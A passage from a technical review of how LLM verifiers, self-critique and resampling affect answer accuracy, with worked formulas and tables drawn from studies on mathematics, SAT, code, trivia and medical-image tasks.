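The first factor is the acceptance precision, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. The formula assumes independent attempts and counts returning no answer as a failure. It gives the same result for a system that stops at the first accepted answer.

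With one attempt, the formula reduces to $pT$, so the filter loses every correct answer it rejects and gains none. Iyengar found such a loss with the patch verifier. Submitting a single patch unchecked resolved 32.5% of the issues, but submitting it only if the verifier scored it above 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the verifier rejected about 23% of the correct patches.

Some systems return the last attempt if the verifier accepts none, as Lu and colleagues did in their study of 37 models. This raises the success rate by $(1-s)^{N-1}pF$, which is the chance that the verifier rejects every attempt and the last attempt is correct. The table compares the two rules for a generator that is right 60% of the time. The moderate verifier accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, while the strict verifier accepts 20% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones.

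| Attempts allowed | Moderate, no answer if all fail | Moderate, last attempt returned | Strict, no answer if all fail | Strict, last attempt returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 60% | 12% | 60% |
| 2 | 63% | 72% | 22% | 64% |
| 5 | 81% | 83% | 46% | 74% |
| 10 | 84% | 84% | 70% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 84% | 94% | 94% |

The strict verifier does best only if the system can make many attempts. Iyengar saw the same pattern with patches, where it was best to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

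Returning the last attempt is safer than returning nothing when only right answers count, but the system can still reject a correct first attempt, run out of retries and return a wrong answer. A rejected last attempt is less likely to be right than an unfiltered answer. With the moderate verifier, it is right only 36% of the time. On a single problem, these losses outweigh the gains on average only if the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

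Hard problems make retries less useful than a model's average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If it had a 27% chance of solving each problem, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems that Iyengar examined.

A strict threshold can be especially harmful on such problems. Bae tested 173 MATH problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time, and allowed an average of two attempts per problem. With a perfect verifier, the system would have solved 25.6% of them. With the best reward model tested, set to accept 1% of wrong answers, it solved only 3.5%, because the verifier accepted just 15% of correct answers. Raising the false acceptance rate to 5% increased the share solved to 12.6%, but the verifier then accepted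 a wrong final answer on 7.2% of the problems.

### Why more attempts stop helping

The system's success rate on a problem can't exceed the acceptance precision, however many attempts it makes, so with the moderate verifier a thousand attempts are hardly better than ten.

This limits how much resampling can improve a weak generator. If a strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers are, no number of retries will let the weak model catch up. Stroebl and colleagues used the ordinary unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were actually correct. Several models in their experiment could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

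Among programs that passed the tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. Yet Iyengar found that the tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a weak model writes so many wrong programs that even a small share of them can make up a large part of the programs that pass.

More attempts can also do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program 1 point, no answer 0 points, and each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty of up to 8 points. Even when they ignored the cost of computing, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and zero for some weak models. The system soon solves the easy tasks, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

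#### Choosing the highest score

If a system instead returns the highest-scoring candidate, then with enough candidates the winner comes from the very top of the score range. The system's accuracy then depends only on how often answers with those scores are correct.

Suppose 60% of a generator's answers are correct, and the verifier scores all of them above 95% of the wrong ones. The other 5% of wrong answers look so convincing that they get the highest scores. They make up only 2% of the generator's output, so choosing the highest-scoring of five candidates raises accuracy from 60% to about 90%. But accuracy falls to 67% with 20 candidates and 13% with 100, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a convincing wrong answer. If a filter instead accepted every answer scoring at least as high as the lowest-scoring correct one, and then picked among them at random, accuracy would approach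 97% with large batches.

Iyengar compared picking the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a combination of many weak verifiers, with choosing among answers that an LLM judge accepted. The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among accepted answers. On GPQA, a single judge verdict did better, with 46–49% compared with about 43% for the highest score.

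Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that accuracy on each problem depends on how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers across all its possible thresholds. For the same amount of computing, resampling until the verifier accepts an answer gives higher accuracy than picking the top-scoring one, though both approach the same accuracy as computing grows without limit. They also proved that you generally can't predict accuracy with a lot of computing from accuracy with a little. In the example above, a test with five candidates would reveal little about what happens with 100.

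#### Asking the verifier again

Taking the majority of several verdicts on each candidate makes a filter more reliable if the verifier's mistakes are mostly random. But if the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer 75% of the time, a majority vote will accept it almost every time.

Iyengar found that voting lowers the limit on accuracy if it increases the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than the acceptance rate for correct answers. In one example, 40% of the answers are correct, and the verifier always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% each have a 75% chance of passing a check, and the others each have a 5% chance. With one verdict per answer, the false acceptance rate is 47% and the limit on accuracy is 56%. With very many verdicts per answer, the false acceptance rate rises to 60% while the acceptance rate for correct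 answers stays at 90%, so the limit falls to 50%.

A higher false acceptance rate alone doesn't prove voting does harm. Suppose the wrong answers are the same but the verifier accepts each correct answer 60% of the time. Voting then raises acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 100% and the precision limit from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested this on real verdicts from eight LLM judges, picking one at random for each call. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking nine calls instead of one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a smaller proportional increase. The precision limit fell on 61% of the problems, but the average limit and the number of correct answers the system returned hardly changed.

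On GPQA, nine calls cut the false acceptance rate by a quarter and improved results by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of candidates. Repeated voting therefore helped on only one of the two benchmarks, and the large loss in the worked example appeared on neither. However, when each call used budget that could have gone to another candidate, always making nine calls was 1.7 points worse than the best plan on MATH-500 and 3.8 points worse on GPQA.

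### False acceptances under a shared budget

In the cases so far, each problem had its own attempts. Bae studied many problems sharing one budget, where each problem leaves the pool once the verifier accepts an answer to it. Bae compared round-robin, which gives every remaining problem a turn, with a policy that favours problems that look solvable from a related model's past results on them. Bae replayed stored answers with an average of 16 attempts per problem and measured the second policy's gain over round-robin in the percentage of problems solved, in percentage points.

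| Generator and problems | No verifier errors | 20% false rejections | 1% false acceptances | 2% false acceptances | 5% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | 11.1 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B, MATH | 11.7 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CodeContests | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

When the verifier rejects a correct answer, the problem stays in the pool and the generator tries it again, so even a 20% false rejection rate reduces the gain only slightly. Accepting a wrong answer removes the problem permanently. With a 5% false acceptance rate, a problem that the generator can never solve has a 56% chance of leaving the pool with a wrong answer within 16 attempts.

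Round-robin then also stops making attempts on hopeless problems, but only because it has returned wrong answers to them, so the better policy loses its advantage. The table therefore shows that a 5% false acceptance rate removes the benefit of allocating attempts more cleverly, not that it makes the verifier worse than none.

Bae's model puts the point where the advantage reaches zero at the false acceptance rate for which

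$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p_i+(1-p_i)A} = u.$$

Here $n$ is the number of problems, $p_i$ is the generator's accuracy on problem $i$, and $u$ is the average number of attempts per problem. Each term on the left is the average number of attempts before the verifier accepts an answer to that problem, assuming no false rejections. When the budget covers all of these attempts, every policy gets an accepted answer to every problem, so the order no longer matters. For Pythia-1.4B, which never solved 64% of the problems, this happens at a false acceptance rate of about 5.5%.

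The verifier needs to be more accurate when the model makes more attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, a false acceptance rate of about 1.6% removes half of the possible advantage for Pythia-1.4B. With 64 attempts, a rate of about 0.4% is enough to do the same. These are old, small models on problems they mostly fail, so the percentages won't carry over to current systems, but more attempts always give wrong answers more chances to pass.

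### Filtering before a majority vote

Many systems use *self-consistency*, which samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer without a verifier. Adding a verifier to filter solutions before the vote can remove enough correct votes that a wrong answer wins, even if a larger share of the remaining solutions is correct.

Suppose a generator writes 20 solutions to a problem whose answer is 12:

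| Final answer | Votes before filtering | Votes after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 8 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Six other answers | 1 each | 0 |

The verifier accepts 62.5% of the correct solutions and 50% of the wrong ones, so it meets the condition for a useful filter, and precision rises from 40% to 45%. But the wrong answer, 15, now wins the vote six to five, because the verifier accepts every solution that gives 15 and rejects three correct ones. The six wrong answers it removes were too scattered to win anyway. With many votes, the correct answer wins only if its share of the votes multiplied by its acceptance rate is greater than the same product for every wrong answer.

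A filter can also do harm just by leaving fewer votes. If there are two possible answers and each solution is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68% of the time with five solutions and 65% with three. A filter that cuts five solutions to one therefore helps only if the one it keeps is right more than 68% of the time.

A good filter can more than make up for the votes it removes. *Not All Votes Count!* (2024) tests a filter that translates each written solution into a program and discards the solution if the program gives a different answer. With 13 open models of up to 13 billion parameters, this method beat ordinary majority voting on all eight mathematical benchmarks, by up to 18% on GSM8K. Running a program is a more independent check than asking a model to reread the solution, so an LLM verdict may not work as well.

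*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts how often overriding the majority answer corrects a wrong answer and how often it replaces a correct one with a wrong one. In its experiments, methods that only chose among the sampled answers often had no correct answer to choose. Filtering or choosing among samples can improve on the majority vote only when the correct answer is present but in the minority.

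A verifier can most easily correct or spoil the final answer when the vote is close. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) reports tests in which a verifier's vote replaced one of seven sampled votes on mathematics problems. One replacement can change the lead by at most two votes, so the analysis covered the 158 of 570 cases with a lead of two or less. Accuracy rose by 15 points when the replacement was a strong verifier's own answer, and by 4.5 points when it was another sample from the generator.

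When each vote counted only as right or wrong, replacing one vote with a weak verifier's verdict lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. When the verifier voted with its own answer instead, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. A wrong verdict adds a vote to the wrong side, whereas a wrong answer usually gets no other votes, so it rarely wins.

A system can also keep all the votes and weight each by the verifier's score, so that a false rejection reduces the weight of a correct vote without removing it. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) tested this on 2024 AIME competition problems with two 1.5-billion-parameter models. With eight or more solutions per problem, weighted voting beat both ordinary majority voting and picking the highest-scoring solution.

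## On which tasks does verification help, and on which does it harm?

A verifier that helps on one kind of question can make answers worse on another, because its error rates depend on what it has to check. If an answer must satisfy explicit rules, the verifier can test them one at a time, but if it depends on remembering a fact, reading an image or making a judgement, checking it may be as hard as answering. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with logic and mathematics than with recall. But tasks also differ in starting accuracy and answer format, and either difference could produce the same pattern.

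### Puzzles with explicit rules

Stav and colleagues present the strongest case for self-correction. They had five models reconsider their answers on several kinds of task, and the largest gains were on Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A is true or B is false", and the solver must make each variable true or false so that all the clauses hold. As with graph colouring, a solution can be hard to find but is quick to check.

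All five models improved on the 234 SAT problems, by 3 to 30 points, and on average they eliminated about two thirds of their errors. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. The damage rate can be higher because it counts only answers that were right at first. Mistral Large started with only 81 correct answers and changed five of them to wrong ones, a damage rate of 6.2%.

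The table compares SAT with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, here in multiple-choice form. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | SAT: $p$ | SAT: $r$ | SAT: $d$ | HLE: $p$ | HLE: $r$ | HLE: $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6.2% | 9.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% | 12% | 77% |
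| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 58% | 0.7% | 16.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% | 16% | 27% |

Every model also scored higher on HLE after revising, by 1 to 7 points, although only DeepSeek's and Flash Lite's gains were statistically significant. Four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, and their scores rose only because they had few right answers to lose. If the questions had six options each, replacing every answer with a random guess would give 17% accuracy, higher than those four models scored before revising. The break-even accuracy is about 89% or higher for every model on SAT, but 14% to 37% on HLE.

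Results on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, were in between. On tasks with open answers, all five models gained between 1 and 12 points. On multiple-choice tasks, three models gained and two lost about a point or less.

Stav and colleagues told the models to check every clause on SAT but asked for a general critique on BBEH and HLE, so the instructions may explain part of the difference. They also didn't test whether answering again from scratch would work as well. A fresh attempt seems unlikely to explain the SAT result, because it would probably not have preserved all 177 of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers.

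### When there is no clear error to find

Stav and colleagues also tested word games, where reconsidering a move may help a model compare strategies even if its first choice wasn't wrong. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. The model reconsidered each clue before giving it. Each target word the partner picked added one point to the score, and each wrong pick subtracted one.

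Claude Haiku 4.5's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It replaced 98.7% of its clues, so it was hardly checking them, just writing second clues that were worse on average. Stav and colleagues suggest changing the prompt when the revision rate is this high.

A high revision rate doesn't always lower the score. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29. Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to revision. In Wordle, another word game, Mistral Large's score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though it changed none of its guesses. Stav and colleagues mark only significant gains, so Haiku's loss in Codenames could be due to chance.

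### Simple rules, unreliable checks

Simple rules make a task easy to check only if the model can apply them. Stechly and colleagues tested this with a 2023 version of GPT-4, now a very old model. The model attempted 100 problems of each kind and critiqued its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In a second set-up, a sound program checked the answers and told GPT-4 only whether each was wrong.

In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, the solver plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names of the actions and conditions disguised.

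| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound checker | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

Graph colouring is about as easy to check as SAT, yet GPT-4 rejected almost every colouring, right or wrong. In its critiques, it cited edges that did not exist and misstated the colours of vertices. Self-critique reduced the number of correct colourings from 16 to 2, even though low starting accuracy normally favours revision.

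In a separate test on Game of 24 expressions that equal 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated the value correctly but still rejected the expression. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of the expressions but accepted only 79.1%.

The two versions of Blocksworld have the same rules and differ only in their wording. Self-critique helped on the familiar version, but on the disguised one GPT-4 rejected 97% of the correct plans. Accuracy on the disguised version fell from 4% to 0%, which is only four problems, but the difference in false rejections is far too large to be chance. Whether a model can check an answer therefore depends on how familiar the problem looks, as well as on its logical structure.

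With the sound checker, most of the improvement came from being able to try again. When GPT-4 answered the original question up to 15 times without feedback, and the checker picked out a correct answer, it solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems and 40% of the colourings. The exception was Blocksworld, where 15 fresh attempts solved 68% of the problems, but telling GPT-4 the first error in each plan raised that to 87%.

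A larger model may be able to apply rules that a smaller one can't. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models solve small sudoku puzzles, score their own solutions and keep the ones that scored well. This raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%, but didn't improve the accuracy of Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Many of the smaller models they tested still improved on grade-school mathematics this way. Song and colleagues suggest this is because models see plenty of checked mathematics during training but little checked sudoku.

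### Remembering a fact and recognising it

Trivia questions have no rules to apply, so Song and colleagues expected that a model could not check a fact it had never learned. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, keeping only the answers a model rated highly changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for the Qwen2 models they report, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly.

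However, models can sometimes recognise a fact they can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and when training moved on to other facts, they lost the ability to confirm it more slowly than the ability to produce it.

Davidson and colleagues saw the same difference when they tested GPT-5.4 on real events. For basketball games from around 2013, it recalled 50% of the scores. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. If those rates held for its own answers, and the ones it rejected were discarded, about 87% of the remaining answers would be correct, up from 50%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the model is likely to accept its own wrong scores more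 often than altered ones.

Revision would also help less than filtering, since knowing that a score is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. The advantage of recognition over recall depends on how much has been written about a subject. Models could both recall and check recent stock-market closing prices, but could do neither for many old lottery numbers.

When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer to a question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A verifier trained this way could therefore approve outdated answers. For the frontier models, more reasoning did not meaningfully improve verification overall.

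### When checking means solving the problem again

With medical images, the main error is accepting wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* covers six small vision-language models that answered questions about images from five medical datasets. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy implies that they also accepted about 84% of their right ones, so their verdicts were weak evidence of whether an answer was right. False acceptances were more common than false rejections in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

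Having a proposed answer doesn't make these questions much easier to answer. To check whether a scan shows fluid on the left side, the verifier has to read the scan, just as the generator did. When the models answered the questions again without access to their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the earlier error or were compatible with it.

This also explains why feedback helped so little. Over five rounds, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Average accuracy fell by 2.6 points, so they must also have changed roughly 8% to 15% of their right answers to wrong ones.

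False acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones for the five models compared. The datasets differ in other ways, so medicine itself may not be the cause. The rates for seven types of medical question, such as identifying anatomy or counting, overlapped so much that no type was reliably safe.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) finds the same bias towards acceptance in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. Models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. They were also often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks. If the answers are the model's own, such a verifier is less accurate than one that accepts every answer, which would be right as often as the model is. Giving the verifier explicit criteria improved its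 accuracy.

### Twenty-nine models on three tasks

Zhang made the broadest comparison, covering 29 open-weight models and 82 model-task combinations. Revision lowered accuracy most often on BoolQ, but the harm looks less severe when measured by the size of the changes, calculated here from the published accuracies.

| Task | Settings | Accuracy fell | Fell by more than 1 point | Rose by more than 1 point | Median change (points) |
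|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 28 | 20 | 8 | 2 | −0.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 28 | 10 | 3 | 8 | +0.1 |
| Corr2Cause (causal inference) | 26 | 9 | 6 | 10 | +0.1 |

For a typical model, revision made little difference on any of these tasks. Scores changed greatly in a few settings, and some of those changes probably have little to do with reasoning. For example, Devstral-2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, where random guessing would score about 50%. Zhang generally counts an unreadable answer as wrong, so a formatting failure could explain much of that fall.

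The largest gain, Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, is also doubtful. Three other models started at exactly 84.77%, which suggests that they gave the same answer to nearly every question and that this answer is usually right. Qwen3-Coder may have gained mostly by giving that answer more often.

Some of the GSM8K scores are suspicious too. Qwen2.5-72B starts at 41%, while the much smaller Phi-4-mini-reasoning starts at 87%. Length limits or answer formats may have lowered the larger model's score more than arithmetic errors did.

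#### Five ways to ask for a revision

Zhang also gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same initial BoolQ answers. In the neutral prompt, Zhang asked the model to double-check its answer and keep it unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Of the other four prompts, two pushed the model to keep its answer, one more strongly than the other, and two pushed it to switch.

All five prompts lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it least. Stronger pressure to switch answers increased repairs, but it increased damage more. The averages have no uncertainty ranges, so small differences between prompts may not be real. Still, the losses on BoolQ do not seem to come from one badly worded prompt.

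#### Choosing which answers to revise

Zhang then trained gates to predict from the first answer whether revising it would help, using signs such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. A gate is useful only if it does better than both revising every answer and revising none. Gates did so in 19 of the 25 BoolQ settings with a gate result, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause.

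| Model and task | Keep every first answer | Revise every answer | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate kept enough good revisions and blocked enough bad ones to turn a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, almost all of the improvement came from revision itself. In the last two rows, the gate blocked revisions that would have helped. Zhang also tried choosing one of the three policies for each setting in advance, but the chosen policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of the 82 settings.

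The gate results may be too optimistic. Some earlier versions of the training program chose their thresholds on the data supplied for validation, and Zhang could not match every reported result to a saved gate and a separate set of test questions. Zhang therefore calls these results exploratory.

Comparing accuracy before and after revision also has limits. Zhang checked two settings against individual records, and one of them, OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K, had 533 correct answers both before and after revision. The system kept the first answer unless the model's output clearly called for a change, which never happened. In 432 cases, the output contained no clear decision, so the system kept the first answer by default.

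The measured effect of revision can depend heavily on the details of a run. Llama-3.1-70B's score on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 36.1% in the main results, but fell from about 35.5% to 8.3% in a separate diagnostic run. Zhang could not establish how the two runs' scoring was related, so does not treat the fall as a real effect of revision.

### Task, starting accuracy or answer format?

Starting accuracy can't explain most of these differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 18 points on SAT, where it started at 76%, and lost half a point on the multiple-choice BBEH tasks, where it started at 35%. If its repair and damage rates had been the same on both, it would have gained more on the BBEH tasks because it started lower there.

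Zhang's results allow a similar comparison across models. Six of them started above 79% on both GSM8K and BoolQ:

| Model | GSM8K: start | GSM8K: change | BoolQ: start | BoolQ: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.2% | +1.6 | 87.7% | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.5% | +6.5 | 87.2% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.2% | +3.1 | 88.9% | −0.8 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 87.3% | +1.4 | 82.3% | −0.6 |
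| Phi-4-reasoning | 95.5% | +0.5 | 84.1% | −9.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 92.5% | −0.3 | 88.0% | −0.6 |

Five of the six gained on GSM8K, but all six lost on BoolQ, even though four of them started lower there. Many of the changes are small, but their direction is fairly consistent. The repair and damage rates themselves therefore seem to differ between the tasks.

The number of possible answers doesn't explain the BoolQ losses either. Changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it right, while a new answer to an arithmetic problem may also be wrong. If models were equally good at deciding which answers to change on both tasks, they should do better on BoolQ than on arithmetic. Formatting is harder to rule out, because Zhang's prompts and rules for extracting answers varied between tasks and models.

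Stav and colleagues tested the effect of task type more directly. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each of the 23 BBEH tasks for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it requires. Gains from self-correction, averaged over the five models, were larger on tasks that were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on those that required more reasoning (0.54). The gains had almost no correlation with starting accuracy (0.05).

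Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained 16 points, while film recommendations, which scored low on both ratings, lost 4. But the ratings are the opinions of two models, and verifiability correlated significantly with gains for only three of the five models tested. For Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation was just 0.13. Geometric shapes lost 2 points despite requiring a lot of reasoning.

Difficulty may also be part of the explanation. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognise correct answers more reliably on easy problems, and that the errors of weak generators are easier to detect than those of strong ones. When a model does well on a task, a verifier may therefore reject fewer correct answers but have more trouble detecting the wrong ones.

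Changing the check while keeping the questions and answers the same is the cleanest way to separate these explanations. *Verification Mirage* does this with a method called MirageCheck. When the verifier accepts an answer, the model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a specific question about the image, such as which side a mark is on, and answers that question without seeing either earlier answer. The original answer stands only if this observation supports it.

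On the same answers, MirageCheck reduced false acceptances to about 40% and raised average balanced accuracy from about 56% to 61%. In the five-round feedback test, final accuracy was 41.3% instead of 38.6%. Differences in starting accuracy or answer format can't explain this gap, because both were the same in the two conditions. But MirageCheck also rejects more correct answers, about 38% compared with 16% before, as implied by its balanced accuracy. After five rounds, it had only kept accuracy at its starting level.

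## Which model should do the checking?

MirageCheck changed how a model checks an answer but kept the model the same. A system can also have another model do the checking. In Tanveer's experiment, an outside reviewer led to a higher final score than self-review, while a much weaker outside reviewer accepted nearly everything. A second model may therefore help because it makes different mistakes or because it is better at the task.

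### Thirty-seven models as verifiers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks: small Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, sudoku, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and four sets of questions on common sense or academic subjects. Each verifier read a problem and an answer, then reasoned before judging whether the answer was correct. The answers came from the verifier itself, from other models in its family (such as other sizes of Qwen3), or from other families.

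Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as acceptance precision minus the solver's starting accuracy. One round of verdicts is enough to estimate it. To test whether it predicts real improvements, they ran resampling with all 144 pairings of 12 models. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three. Lu and colleagues averaged each pair's results over all the benchmarks, so the measure may predict less well for a single task.

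Verification helped least when models checked their own answers, slightly more when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and most when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own answers by checking them. They accepted more of the wrong answers that they or models from the same family had written, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

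Part of this gap would appear even if no model favoured its own answers, because the three averages cover different solvers. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is always strong, whereas the other families include weak solvers with many errors to remove. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, it raises precision by 25 points, to 75%, for a solver that starts at 50% accuracy, but by only about 6 points for one that starts at 90%.

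Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' written solutions were. Across 108 solver-verifier pairs from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain from verification was smaller. A second measure, based on how predictable the verifier found the solver's text, gave the same result across families. This is consistent with similar models missing the same errors. But strong solvers may also resemble each other more than weak ones do, so the solver's strength could again explain some of the effect.

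Training models to reason widened the gap between checking their own answers and checking those of others. It raised the solving accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35% on average and that of Qwen2.5 models by 8%. The trained models rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and gained less from checking themselves. Some of that loss is arithmetic, since a better solver leaves fewer errors to remove. The trained models also became better at checking other families, which is harder to explain away. (The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Lu and colleagues count a model's untrained version as another family, so a trained Qwen3 gets some very weak answers to check.)

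Gains were larger on logic and mathematics in all three settings. Checks by other models also brought larger gains on tasks that were easier for solvers, but self-checks did not.

### Do models miss their own mistakes?

Separating self-bias from the solver's strength requires every verifier to judge the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* reports such a test, in which six small vision-language models judged their own and one another's errors on medical images without being told which model had made them. After adjusting for some verifiers being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios between 2.3 and 8.5. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of another model's errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own comparable errors.

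The models probably misread the image in the same way both times, since a fresh attempt so often repeated the original error. But the test covered only wrong answers. If a model also accepts more of its own right answers, self-checking could be poor at catching errors and still do little damage.

A false belief could have the same effect as a misread image. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checks by several open models were useful on school science questions but unreliable on TruthfulQA, whose questions elicit common misconceptions. A model may detect that its reasoning was weak but still miss that a fluent answer is false.

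Using a different model as the verifier doesn't guarantee better answers. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* reports results for two models in both roles. When the stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied verdicts on gpt-4o-mini's answers, accuracy in close votes rose by 24.2 points. When gpt-4o-mini supplied verdicts on DeepSeek's answers, accuracy in those votes fell by 11.2 points.

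The checker's strength may also explain much of why outside checks did better than self-checks in *PROVE* (2026), another test with medical images. *PROVE* measures the chance that a check ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Outside checks scored 0.82 overall and self-checks 0.73. But GPT-5.4 did all the outside checking, and it scored 0.80 when checking its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.64 when checking theirs.

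A model may also favour its own answers when it ranks them against others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges ranked them. Two recent GPT models showed the largest effect. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a test of 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. It also cites evidence that strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right.

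### Hard problems and strong generators

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and 14 open models check one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They rated each question's difficulty by how often the models answered it correctly.

Problem difficulty mainly affected the false rejection rate. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, verifiers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The detection rate showed no clear trend with difficulty.

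GPT-4o rejected a correct answer from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on a hard problem about two bags of balls. Each bag holds one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, then Bob moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob chooses from are the colour Alice moved. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. If so, a verifier that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer.

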